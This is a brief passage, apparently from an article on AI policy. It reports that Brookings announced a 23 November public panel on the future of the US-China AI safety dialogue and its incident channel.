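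Experts have continued their discussions since. Brookings announced a public panel for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel.
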